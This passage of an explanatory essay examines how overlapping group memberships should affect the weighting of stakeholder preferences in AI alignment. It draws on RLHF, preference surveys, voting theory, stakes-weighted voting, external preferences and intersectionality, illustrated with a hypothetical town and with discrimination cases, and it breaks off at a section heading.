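# Whether overlapping group memberships should shape how AI weights stakeholder interests

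## How group membership enters the question of whose preferences an AI follows

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude serves many people, who do not all want the same things from it. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions, preferences and norms. When people disagree, a developer needs a way to turn many views into one pattern of behaviour. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine differing individual preferences into a collective decision. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of recent research, applies it to language models. Different methods of combining people's judgments suit different ideas of a good collective result.

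An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision, ranking or training target. The weight of a person or group is how much their input changes the result. A stakeholder is any person or body whose interests the AI system's behaviour affects. Besides users, Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, lists non-users whom the system's decisions affect, the system's designers, and society at large.

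Nearly every stakeholder belongs to several groups. A woman may also be a pensioner, a Catholic and a rural resident. If a developer gives weight to groups, it may count a person in three of them more than a person in one. A developer that ignores groups may miss interests held only by people who belong to two particular groups at once. Whether overlapping memberships should change how much a person counts is a question about both fairness and measurement.

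### How many people's preferences reach one system

The best-known way to train an AI on people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. People then compare different answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers numerically. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for departing too far from the model trained in the first step.

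The standard reward model uses a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, and P for the probability that a rater prefers y to another answer y′. Then

ln[P / (1 − P)] = r(x, y) − r(x, y′).

The formula has no term for the rater. Suppose 100 people each compare the two answers once, and 80 prefer y. The best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and training pushes the assistant towards y for everybody. The gap would be the same whether the 20 dissenters were scattered through the population or were all the speakers of one language. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the common assumption behind this, which is that there is one fixed preference to estimate and disagreement among raters is noise around it.

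According to Lambert, RLHF is now one of several training methods, and it mainly shapes style and other preferences that are hard to specify.

Group membership can also enter through a written document. In January 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a new "constitution", a long statement of the values and conduct it wants from the model. Claude uses the document to generate example conversations, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers, all of which Anthropic can use to train later models. Rankings that human raters would provide under RLHF can thus come from a model applying the text, which shifts influence over the result to whoever shapes the text. For this version Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts and input from earlier Claude models. A constitution can also come from the public, as in the experiment reported in *Collective Constitutional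 AI* (2024).

Surveys are a third way for group membership to enter, because a developer can use them to revise its existing rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four candidate answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer is a matter of opinion. OpenAI compared these rankings with those of a reasoning model that it had told to apply the Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behaviour. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Staff turned them into proposed amendments, adopted some, deferred others and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility, so the survey was advisory. It also concerned an older version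 of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises the rulebook around five values.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against the idea that an AI serving many people should aim to satisfy their combined preferences, an idea it describes as a common assumption in the field. It proposes instead that an AI system follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that stakeholders negotiate those norms. Somebody would still have to decide who takes part in the negotiation and who can block an agreement, which again raises the question of how groups should count.

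### A town of 100 people

A hypothetical town of 100 people shares one AI assistant for its public services. Residents differ in where they live and which language they speak.

| | Majority language | Minority language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Rural | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A partition divides a population so that everyone is in exactly one group. Urban and rural residents form a partition of the town, and so do the speakers of the two languages. Overlapping groups share members. Ten people are both rural residents and minority-language speakers, so those two groups have 50 memberships in total but only 40 people.

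A marginal is the share of the population with a single attribute, such as the 30% of the town that is rural or the 20% that speaks the minority language. An intersectional cell is the group of people with the same value on every attribute under consideration, such as the ten rural minority-language speakers. The four cells also form a partition, meaning each resident belongs to exactly one of them.

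The total sizes of two groups (the marginals) do not determine how many people belong to both. A town of 100 people with 30 rural residents and 20 minority-language speakers could have anywhere from 0 to 20 people in both groups. If language were unrelated to residence, the expected number would be six. This town has ten, because half of its minority-language speakers live in rural areas, compared with a quarter of its majority-language speakers.

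The number of cells also doubles with each yes-or-no attribute, so ten attributes make 1,024 cells, far more than the town has inhabitants. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) describe the resulting trade-off in survey data, where finer divisions can reveal differences that single attributes hide but leave fewer people in each cell, which makes those differences harder to estimate.

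### Where groups can make a difference

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes the choices a developer faces: who should provide input, what kind of feedback to collect, and how to combine and use it. Group membership can matter when the developer picks the people, when it combines their feedback, and when it checks whom the finished system serves well.

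**Whom the developer asks.** Suppose the town council surveys ten residents at random. On average, one will be a rural minority-language speaker, but there is about a one in three chance that none will be. The council could set quotas that match each group's share of the town, with three rural residents and two minority-language speakers. But it could meet both quotas with five urban majority-language speakers, three rural majority-language speakers and two urban minority-language speakers, which leaves out rural minority-language speakers entirely. Only a separate quota for rural minority-language speakers guarantees that the sample includes them.

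Exclusion can also come from a practical requirement that mentions no group. Participants in OpenAI's survey had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language, and OpenAI lists this requirement as a source of selection bias. The Stanford chapter describes a subtler case, in which an AI system learns from academics how to help them review papers. A senior professor writes 800-word reviews, while a postdoctoral researcher who works 60-hour weeks writes 400 words but may know the subject just as well. If the developer gathers more data from people who write longer reviews, the system will learn the professor's preferences better. It will then suit professors better, so they will use it more and supply even more data. The chapter suggests stratified sampling, which sets a minimum number of people from each group but requires more answers to reach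 the same overall accuracy.

Even when a developer asks everyone for their preferences, the way it combines the answers can give some people more weight than others. In RLHF, each comparison is normally one training example, so a person who makes fifty comparisons has about fifty times the influence of a person who makes one, unless the developer corrects for it. Groups whose members have less spare time therefore get less weight, even though nobody decided they should.

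*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) shows how many such decisions go into a single score. It uses data from OpenAI's survey, whose participants also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10. To score an answer, the researchers multiply the mean rating of each criterion it satisfies by the fourth root of the number of people who rated that criterion, and add up the products. They then divide the sum by the highest score an answer could reach. Participants could write in their own criteria, but nobody else saw these, so each has a single rating. A need that most people would never think of can therefore enter the score, but with half the multiplier of a ready-made criterion that sixteen people rated.

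A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four compatible criteria for each prompt, those with the highest average ratings. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among the participants. They hold that no single way of aggregating is correct, and they suggest reporting results under other weightings or by subgroup where opinion splits. OpenAI made a similar choice when it amended the Model Spec, concentrating on preferences shared across the crowd. A preference held only by one small group was therefore unlikely to become a rule this way, however strongly its members felt.

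**Whose results the developer checks.** Suppose the town's assistant works for everyone except the ten rural minority-language speakers, for whom it always fails. Its success rate is 90% averaged over residents, 75% averaged over the four cells with each cell counting equally, and zero in the worst cell. Wu and Bodhwani discuss these three ways of reporting and say none is universally correct, because the right one depends on what the developer claims to have achieved.

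Errors can also cancel out. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer a certain option. A model that swaps the two figures still predicts the right overall share, 50%. In the town, errors can cancel out even when the council looks at every group separately. Suppose the council asks the assistant to estimate how many residents would use a telephone advice line.

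| Cell | Residents | Would use the line | Assistant's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, majority language | 60 | 24 | 18 |
| Rural, majority language | 20 | 6 | 12 |
| Urban, minority language | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Rural, minority language | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The estimate is right for the whole town (40), for rural residents (14), for urban residents (26) and for the speakers of each language (30 and 10). Yet it is off by six people in every cell, which is 10% of residents in the largest cell and 60% in each of the two minority-language cells. An audit by residence and then by language would miss this error. An audit of each combination of residence and language would reveal it, but in a cell of ten, one person's change of mind moves the result by ten percentage points. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to publish cell sizes and uncertainty with any subgroup result.

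### What to do with disagreement, and whose it is

Wu and Bodhwani survey research on pluralistic alignment, which holds that an AI system should represent human disagreement instead of averaging it away. They distinguish between the objective and the human reference, which this research often conflates. The objective is what the model should do with disagreement. It might present the range of views people hold, answer faithfully from one stated perspective, or give each answer as often as people give it. The human reference is the set of people whose judgments define success, which can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup.

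A claim about an AI system needs both an objective and a reference. "The assistant reflects local opinion" could be true of the town as a whole, false of its rural residents, and true of its urban minority-language speakers. Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, 29 stated an objective and a reference clearly enough to classify. Some of the 29 tested more than one combination, so there are 38 entries, 14 of which used subgroups as the reference. The classification does not show how many of those 14 looked at intersections rather than a single attribute such as age.

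Naming the reference does not settle how much each group's preferences should count. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish finding out what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. Even if the town council knew the opinions of everyone in all four cells, it would still have to choose a rule for combining them.

### Three broad answers

One answer is to count individuals and ignore groups. Each of the 100 residents has one unit of weight, regardless of where they live or what language they speak. The council might still use quotas to make a sample resemble the town, but it would give a rural minority-language speaker's answers the same weight as anyone else's.

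Another approach is to give weight to named groups. The council draws up a list, perhaps rural residents and minority-language speakers, and gives each group a number of seats, a share of the vote or a multiplier. Someone has to choose the groups and the amounts, and decide how to treat the ten people who belong to two listed groups.

The last approach guarantees something to every group that meets a general test, usually one of size and agreement, so it needs no list of groups. If the assistant follows ten principles, for example, the council could guarantee one of them to any tenth of the town that agrees on what it should be. The ten rural minority-language speakers would qualify if they agreed with one another, and so would ten dog owners from all over town.

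## When counting someone through several groups is double counting

A council that gives weight to named groups must decide what to do about residents who belong to several of them. The simplest method is to add up their memberships. Each group g receives a weight v_g, its members share that weight equally, and each person collects a share from every group they are in. Writing |g| for the number of people in group g, the total weight of person i is

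W_i = Σ v_g / |g|, summed over all groups g that contain i.

If the council sets each group's weight equal to its size, each membership is worth 1, and a person's total is the number of groups they belong to. This is harmless when everyone belongs to the same number of groups. In the town of 100, each resident belongs to one residence group and one language group, so everyone has a total of 2 and votes come out as they would if the council ignored groups.

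The method distorts the result when some people belong to more groups than others. Suppose the council gives everyone one vote, plus another for living in a rural area and another for speaking the minority language. Urban majority-language speakers have one vote, rural minority-language speakers have three, and everyone else has two. The ten rural minority-language speakers make up 10% of the town but cast 30 of the 150 votes, or 20%. If people can choose to join a group, such as a club, their weight also depends on whether they have the time and money to join.

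Some elections give people extra votes for extra ties to a place. Goss (2017) reports in *Voting Rights and Australian Local Democracy* that local election rules in five of Australia's six states include property qualifications, voting rights for corporations and plural voting, in which one person can cast more than one vote. Tasmanian law allows plural voting but caps it at two votes per voter in any municipal election.

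### Equal weight for groups of unequal size

If the council gives each of the four groups a quarter of the total weight, an urban majority-language speaker gets 0.25/70 from the urban group and 0.25/80 from the majority-language group, for a total of about 0.0067. The table compares this result with two other schemes, one that counts all residents equally and one that gives each of the four cells a quarter of the weight.

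| Cell | Residents | Weight of each resident, four equal groups | Cell's share, four equal groups | Cell's share, equal persons | Cell's share, equal cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, majority language | 60 | 0.0067 | 40.2% | 60% | 25% |
| Rural, majority language | 20 | 0.0115 | 22.9% | 20% | 25% |
| Urban, minority language | 10 | 0.0161 | 16.1% | 10% | 25% |
| Rural, minority language | 10 | 0.0208 | 20.8% | 10% | 25% |

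A proposal that only the urban majority-language speakers support would pass under the equal-persons scheme, where they hold 60% of the weight, and fail under the other two.

Each rural minority-language speaker has about three times the weight of an urban majority-language speaker because their groups are smaller. Everyone in the town belongs to two groups, but a group of 20 receives the same total weight as a group of 80, so each of its members receives four times as much from it. Counting people through a second group can also reduce their weight. If the council had used language alone and given each language group half the weight, the ten rural minority-language speakers would have held 25%. Adding residence lowers their share to 20.8%, because the rural group's weight is divided among 30 people instead of 20.

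The choice of v_g also affects how people organise. If groups count by size, people gain by joining more of them. If every registered group gets one vote, a club of twenty can double its votes by splitting into two clubs of ten. One remedy is to give each person one unit of weight and divide it among their groups. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) does this for donors on a crowdfunding platform, so that members of many groups do not gain outsized influence.

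### One interest twice, or two interests

Double counting occurs when the same interest of the same person enters an aggregation more than once. A person can have a large weight without being double counted. Suppose a rural association collects 30 signatures for an evening bus, and a minority-language association collects 20 for the same bus. If ten rural minority-language speakers sign both petitions, a council that adds the totals will count 50 supporters when there are only 40. The council would have to compare names to find the right number.

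Suppose instead that the language association petitions for translated timetables. The same ten people appear on both petitions, but wanting a bus and wanting a timetable they can read are different interests. If the council struck their names from one petition to avoid double counting, it would understate the demand for either the bus or the translation.

A nurse may also be a patient at the hospital where she works. If the hospital surveys staff about shifts and patients about waiting times, she should answer both surveys, since they cover different subjects. If the hospital asks both groups whether the cafeteria should open on Sundays and adds the answers together, it counts her preference twice.

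It is harder to say how much she should count when one decision affects two of her interests. Suppose the hospital is considering an AI scheduler that would shorten waiting times by moving nurses between shifts at short notice. She would gain a little as a patient and lose a lot as a nurse. If the hospital gave her one vote in each role, her votes would cancel out, even though she would be worse off overall. With a single vote, she would weigh the two interests herself and vote against the scheduler. A third method would weight her by how much worse off she would be. Choosing between the last two methods requires a view about what makes a person's weight fair.

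### The argument from equal persons

The usual slogan for equal weight is "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". John Stuart Mill attributed it to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, and Guidi (2008), in *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one*, traces its history as a principle of equal consideration of interests. An argument for equal weights can start from that principle:

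1. Each person's interests matter as much as the equal interests of anyone else.
2. An aggregation rule should therefore give people different weights only for a reason that bears on how much their interests matter in the decision.
3. Belonging to more groups, or to smaller ones, is not in itself such a reason.
4. No other reason for unequal weights is both sound and possible to apply fairly.
5. So everyone should have the same weight.

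The first three premises are enough to rule out adding up memberships. A resident's need for a bus does not grow when they join a chess club, or when the council lists chess players as a group. Concluding that everyone should have equal weight also requires the fourth premise, which is much easier to dispute.

Bentham's slogan does not justify giving everyone equal weight. *Utilitarianism, Rights and Equality* (2009) describes a common reading of it as only a reminder to a utilitarian legislator to include everyone's interests in the calculation. A utilitarian who follows this advice will still give more importance to a large loss than to a small one. Ben-David, in *Security, Equality, Impartiality, and Bentham's Dictum*, thinks later readers misunderstood Bentham, who may have meant only to state a limitation of the principle of utility. Supporters of equal weight can appeal to democratic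 theory instead. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-making* says political theorists widely regard equal weight for each individual's opinion as the defining feature of democracy, and quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl on the equal intrinsic worth of all human beings. But equal worth leads to equal weight only if people's interests in the decision are also roughly equal, or if nobody can fairly measure the differences.

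Election standards treat equal votes as a strong presumption with narrow exceptions. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, holds that all voters should have the same number of votes. Its *Report on Dual Voting for Persons Belonging to National Minorities* (2008) examines Slovenia, then the only country to grant such rights. Members of the Italian and Hungarian minorities there could vote in the general election and also for a representative of their own minority. The commission concluded that a country can justify a second vote only if no less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim, the arrangement is transitional, and the minority is small. It objected less to reserved seats, which can change a vote's weight without giving anyone a second one. One drawback it noted is that people must declare their ethnic or linguistic identity to benefit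 from seats reserved for minorities.

In *Double Voting*, Goodin and Tanasoca (2014) extend equality from single elections to all of a person's votes taken together. They ask why dual citizens may vote in two countries if it is wrong to vote twice in one election. Their ideal is that everyone should have equal power over the world through voting. Each person would have the same total voting power, and someone with interests in several places would divide it among them.

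Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, object that this equalises votes for their own sake rather than for their purpose, which they take to be control over one's own life. They imagine Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Each falls in love with someone in Australia and so acquires an interest in its border rules. Because France is the more powerful country, Albert already has more power over the world, so Goodin and Tanasoca's ideal would give him less say than Brita on the Australian rules, although the rules affect both in the same way. The example is strong if the aim is to let people shape their own lives, but weaker if the aim is to stop anyone from accumulating power.

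### The argument that weight should follow stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, reject the fourth premise. They hold that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, meaning how much the options differ in their effect on that person's interests. Like defenders of equal votes, they start from equal respect for persons. But when decisions affect people unequally, as they often do, equal power allows people with little to lose to overrule people with a great deal to lose, which they regard as disrespectful to the second group. They add that people have more control over their own lives if they have more say in the decisions that affect them most. In a national election, where they think stakes are roughly equal, their principle supports one vote each.

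Their remaining argument is a theorem. Let I_i(x) measure how well option x serves person i's interests. Let f be an increasing function that converts this measure into social value. In a choice between x and y, give person i the weight

|f(I_i(x)) − f(I_i(y))|.

If everyone votes according to their interests, the option that wins a weighted majority is the one with the larger total of f(I_i) over the whole population. This is because the votes for x add up to what its supporters would gain, and the votes for y add up to what x's opponents would lose, so x wins exactly when the gains exceed the losses. Because the rule ranks options by a single number, it cannot produce the cycles that majority voting sometimes produces, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

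Suppose the town council must decide whether its assistant should answer in both languages, which would make it slower. Each rural minority-language speaker would gain 7 units, because they live far from any office that offers help in person. Each urban minority-language speaker would gain 3, and each majority-language speaker would lose 1. For simplicity, let f leave these numbers unchanged. The proposal fails by 80 to 20 under equal votes but passes by 100 to 80 under stakes weighting, with the ten rural minority-language speakers holding 70 of the 180 units of weight, or 39%. They might hold almost no weight in a decision about parking in the town centre.

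Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula has no term for group membership. People who belong to two groups get more weight when their situation gives them more to gain or lose. A second membership that changes nothing for them adds no weight. The formula also combines the nurse's two interests into a single stake. If the scheduler would improve her situation by 2 as a patient and worsen it by 5 as a nurse, she has a stake of 3 against the scheduler.

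The council could give priority to those who are badly off by choosing an f that flattens out as people become better off. If f is the square root, a rise from 1 to 4 counts as much as a rise from 9 to 16. Anyone made worse off by several disadvantages would then gain weight, though again because of their situation.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not treat strong feelings as a stake. They also reject Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, because knowledge confers no right to represent other people's interests. They would not give parents extra votes for their children on the main political issues either, because they see no reason to think parents are especially good judges of children's long-term political interests.

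#### Measuring stakes and inflating them

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a council able to measure stakes would still need a vote to find the best option, because stakes show how much a decision matters to someone but not which side they are on. For example, it may know that a flood barrier matters most to people living near the river without knowing whether they want it.

Stakes are still hard to measure. According to Angell and Huseby, who defend stakes weighting, doing so requires knowing how many of a person's interests a decision affects, how important each is to that person, and how far the decision affects it. They concede that an official body might find this information very hard to gather, and that collecting it might intrude on people's privacy. The weights also change with each pair of options, so an AI developer would need a new set for every disputed behaviour.

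Rough information about stakes may still be better than none. Suppose 51 people prefer option x by one unit each, and 49 people prefer y by 100 units each. A majority vote selects x, which gives up 4,900 units of benefit to gain 51. Social choice theorists call this kind of failure distortion. Without further assumptions, it has no upper limit, because the 100 could be replaced by any larger number. *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) shows that reweighting voters by their stakes makes it possible to set a limit.

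Their result depends on knowing something about people's stakes, which people have a reason to exaggerate. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that nobody gains by voting insincerely once the weights are fixed, but people can still overstate their stakes beforehand. Self-reported ratings have the same weakness. In OpenAI's survey, anyone who gave the criteria only extreme ratings would have moved the averages further than someone with the same opinions who used the middle of the scale. A council could avoid self-reports by using group membership as a proxy, such as by assuming that rural residents have a high stake in bus services. But the proxy would give weight to rural residents who never take the bus, and none to a city nurse who works nights at a rural clinic. If the council added together two proxies for the same need, such as living in a rural area and living far from a hospital, it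 would be double counting again.

Wealth raises another difficulty, because a person with many properties and investments has many interests. Angell and Huseby accept that some rich people would sometimes have more influence than some poor people under their scheme, but they give two reasons why they don't expect the rich to dominate. First, a large sum of money is not necessarily a large interest, so a small community that might lose a site important to its way of life could outweigh a billionaire's investment. Second, if autonomy matters more for people who have little of it, their interests count for more. This second reason makes weights depend on a moral judgment about who needs autonomy most.

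Angell and Huseby criticise Brighouse and Fleurbaey for a similar dependence. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want a theory of justice to determine what counts as a stake, but people disagree about justice, and Angell and Huseby think citizens should settle that disagreement by voting. The objection applies with some force to an AI developer, which would choose a theory of justice for millions of users. Angell and Huseby also object, less convincingly, that on Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view two equally well-off people have equal stakes even if a decision hugely affects one and barely affects the other. Under the formula in the theorem, the person who is hugely affected has a much larger weight.

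A voting system can also take stakes into account without weighting votes. *Proportionality in Its Place* proposes that citizens do the weighting as they deliberate. They first make claims based on how a decision would affect them, then consider everyone's claims when deciding how to vote. Nobody has to assign official weights, but people with high stakes must rely on the majority to take their claims seriously.

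### Preferences about other people

So far, each resident has voted only on what they want for themselves. People also have preferences about what happens to others, and these can bring back double counting even when everyone has one vote.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called preferences about what other people do or get "external", and preferences about one's own actions or gains "personal". As The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's entry *Preference* explains, Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that a calculation in which everyone counts for one should ignore external preferences. It should include my wish to be rich and yours, but not my wish that you be poor.

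Suppose the town can afford one new feature for its assistant. The 20 minority-language speakers want translation, 25 drivers want to pay for parking through the assistant, and the other 55 residents would use neither. On personal preferences alone, parking wins by 25 to 20. If ten of the 55 vote for translation because they are fond of the minority-language speakers, translation wins by 30 to 25, and each minority-language speaker's wish has in effect counted one and a half times. Dislike has the opposite effect. With only 15 drivers, translation would win by 20 to 15, but if ten other residents voted for parking because they resent the minority, parking would win by 25 to 20.

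Miller and colleagues express the problem mathematically. Let u_j be the benefit that person j gets from a project, and α_ij the sympathy that person i has for person j. Person i then acts to increase the sum of α_ij·u_j over everybody, including themselves. When Miller and colleagues measure social welfare, however, they add up only the personal benefits u_j and subtract the project's cost, explicitly to avoid double counting. If they added up what people act on instead, person j's benefit would have the weight

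α_1j + α_2j + … + α_nj,

which is the total sympathy that everyone has for j. A popular person would count for more than a lonely one. Because Miller and colleagues expect sympathy to correlate with shared membership, someone in two close-knit groups could gain weight from both, even if the aggregation rule never mentioned a group.

Their example concerns quadratic funding, which subsidises projects so that each one's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A hundred people giving $1 each would secure $10,000, while one person giving $100 would secure only $100. In the example, two people would benefit from one project, and a third person would benefit as much as each of them from another. Many others would gain nothing from either project but donate to the second because they care about the third person. As the number of these donors grows, the second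 project's share of a limited subsidy approaches 100%, although the first would help twice as many people.

The economist John Harsanyi first proposed a narrower exclusion, for a different reason. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he excluded preferences that stem from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. In his version of utilitarianism, our obligations to others rest on goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help that person hurt another. That reasoning does not exclude kind preferences. But in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), he wrote that all external preferences should be left out of social utility, which excludes those of the ten sympathetic residents as well as those of the ten resentful ones.

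The main reply is that this discards sincere moral views. A resident with no special fondness for those who would benefit may still support translation because they believe a town should serve all its residents. It would be odd for the council to ignore that judgment about what the town ought to do while counting a driver's wish for convenience. Brighouse and Fleurbaey see no problem with people voting for the social good, since on the whole this adds to the majority for good options. The donors in Miller and colleagues' example are different because they consider only one person's benefit.

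Excluding external preferences would also leave some stakeholders out entirely. Young children and the town's future residents cannot answer a survey, so their interests can enter only through other people's concern for them. Including that concern counts their interests once. The double-counting objection therefore applies only when the people a preference is about are already counted directly.

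The line between personal and external preferences is difficult to draw in practice. The Penguin Dictionary notes that critics doubt a clear one exists. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses moral, altruistic and antisocial preferences separately, along with personal preferences based on external ones. A resident who wants to use the assistant only in the majority language has a personal preference, but it may come from hostility to the minority.

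The distinction matters a good deal to AI developers because much of what they ask people is external in Dworkin's sense. Someone who ranks answers to a question about politics or pseudoscience is often expressing a view about how an assistant should answer other people. A developer that threw out every such view would have little left. It could instead ask two questions, such as "Would you use answers in the minority language?" and "Should the town provide them?", and keep the results separate. Answers to the first are evidence of who has a stake, while answers to the second are judgments, on which a resident who belongs to two affected groups has no more claim to a second vote than anyone else.

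## What intersectionality implies for representation and weight

People who belong to two groups can have an interest that neither group shares. Suppose the town council offers two kinds of help with official forms. Rural residents can phone a helpline, but it operates only in the majority language. Minority-language speakers can see an interpreter, who works only at the town hall. The ten rural minority-language speakers cannot understand the helpline and live too far away to visit the interpreter easily. They need an interpreter by phone, which hardly anyone else has reason to request.

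Intersectionality is an approach that examines how attributes such as race, sex and class interact to shape people's lives. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), where she criticised American discrimination law, feminist theory and antiracist politics. The idea is older, and *A Feminist Account of Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness* (Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues, 2025) traces it to earlier activism by Black women.

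### The General Motors case

Crenshaw's first example is a lawsuit that five Black women brought against General Motors (GM) over layoffs at its St. Louis assembly plant. According to the Eighth Circuit's 1977 ruling on appeal, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*, the plant had employed only one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970. By late 1973, 155 of its roughly 8,500 workers were Black women. In January 1974, during a recession, GM laid off about a quarter of the workforce, starting with its most recent hires. Every Black woman except the janitor lost her job. The plaintiffs argued that the seniority system perpetuated GM's earlier discrimination, without which they would have applied years sooner.

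The trial court held that the plaintiffs could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not a combination of the two. It rejected the sex claim partly because GM had employed women for years, but Crenshaw points out that those women were white. The court recommended that the plaintiffs merge their race claim with another race lawsuit against GM. They replied that this would defeat the purpose of their suit, which they had brought specifically for Black women.

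This reasoning has a gap. Suppose an employer hires white women for its offices and Black men for its assembly line, but never hires a Black woman. It could cite the white women as proof that it does not discriminate by sex, and the Black men as proof that it does not discriminate by race. The law would offer separate remedies for sex and race discrimination, but a Black woman could obtain neither.

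The judge also feared that a combined claim would create a "super-remedy" and give Black women greater standing than Black men. This is close to the double-counting objection. But the plaintiffs wanted one remedy for one harm, not separate compensation for being Black and for being women. A court could see the full harm only by considering both attributes together.

The appeal court did not entirely accept the trial court's reasoning, though it upheld part of the judgment on other grounds. Three years later, the Fifth Circuit took the opposite view on combined claims in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980). Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, had applied for a post that went to a Black man. Women held 16 of the agency's 36 supervisory positions. The court held that an employer accused of discriminating against Black women cannot defend itself by showing that it treats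 Black men and white women fairly, and it sent the case back for the trial court to consider her combined claim. The court could recognize a claim that separate tests for race and sex had missed without assuming that her interests mattered more than anyone else's.

Crenshaw writes that the discrimination Black women face sometimes resembles what white women face, sometimes resembles what Black men face, and often combines the effects of both. But sometimes it is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination", because it targets them as Black women. Her claim implies that some interests are not the sum of the interests tied to each attribute, but it does not follow that every pair of attributes produces such interests. We would need evidence to know whether rural minority-language speakers have them. We would also need evidence to know whether people at an intersection judge an AI system's answers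 differently, which studies of human raters have tested.

A formula makes the claim more precise. Let R be 1 for rural residents and 0 for others, let L be 1 for minority-language speakers and 0 for others, and suppose the time it takes someone to complete a form is

a + bR + cL + dRL.

If the two disadvantages added up, d would be zero. Suppose the form takes an urban majority-language speaker 20 minutes, a rural majority-language speaker 30 and an urban minority-language speaker 40. Adding the two delays of 10 and 20 minutes to the basic 20 predicts 50 minutes for a rural minority-language speaker. If the trip to the town hall brings the actual time to 180 minutes, d is 180 minus 50, or 130.

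Even with a correct value of d, the council would not know what these residents need. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, stresses that intersectional harm is different in kind, not merely racism and sexism amplifying each other. An interpreter on the phone is a different service from longer helpline hours or a second interpreter at the town hall.

This also counts against schemes that add weight for each group membership. A council that gives rural minority-language speakers one extra vote for each of their two groups is treating their situation as the sum of two separate ones. If the only options on the ballot are longer helpline hours and a second interpreter at the town hall, having three votes each will not get them what they need.

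### Being asked, being present and counting for more

Crenshaw's argument can seem to support three demands on behalf of people at an intersection: that the council ask them what they need, that they be present when it makes decisions, and that their interests count for more.

Intersectionality most directly implies that people who belong to overlapping groups should be asked about their needs. A survey that reports results for rural residents and then for minority-language speakers can easily miss a need confined to people who are both. The council can fix this without changing anyone's weight. It could interview ten people from each of the four combinations of location and language, then let each urban majority-language speaker's answers stand for six residents, each rural majority-language speaker's for two, and everyone else's for one. The answers of the ten rural minority-language speakers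 would then make up 10% of the total.

A survey could in principle collect everything the council needs to know, so the case for presence needs a further reason. Survey respondents answer the questions that someone else thought to ask. Crenshaw gives an example from debates about poverty. The sociologist William Julius Wilson, in *The Truly Disadvantaged* (1987), blamed the decline of marriage among Black Americans on the loss of jobs for unskilled Black men, and his proposals began with getting those men back into work and families. Crenshaw agrees that the men need jobs, but she objects that Wilson mentions day care and job training for single mothers only in passing and never considers reforms designed to support those mothers directly. A survey about his proposals would have revealed the omission only if it left room for other ideas.

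Two more of Crenshaw's cases concern who can represent whom in court. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, a court refused to let a Black woman represent all the women at her company because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. She had to prove her case with figures on Black women alone. There were so few Black women that promoting two of them would have brought their share of supervisors up to the expected level, and the court found no proof of discrimination. In *Payne v. Travenol*, a court found extensive racial discrimination at a pharmaceutical plant but limited the remedy to Black women, because it thought the Black women who had sued could not represent Black men.

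Crenshaw objects that a white woman may be no better placed to represent all women than a Black woman is. Likewise, a council designing the seats on a panel should not assume that a rural minority-language speaker can speak only for the other nine rural minority-language speakers, because that person also shares experiences with other rural residents, such as waiting for a rural bus.

Giving a group a seat on a panel can also increase its members' weight. Rural minority-language speakers are a tenth of the town's residents, so one seat on a panel of ten matches their share of the population, but one seat on a panel of five gives them a fifth of the votes. Citizens' assemblies face the same problem if they set quotas for combinations of attributes. The council could enlarge the panel, or let it draft the options and then give every resident one vote on them. Either way, rural minority-language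 speakers would help set the agenda without having more than an equal say in the decision.

#### Why extra weight needs another premise

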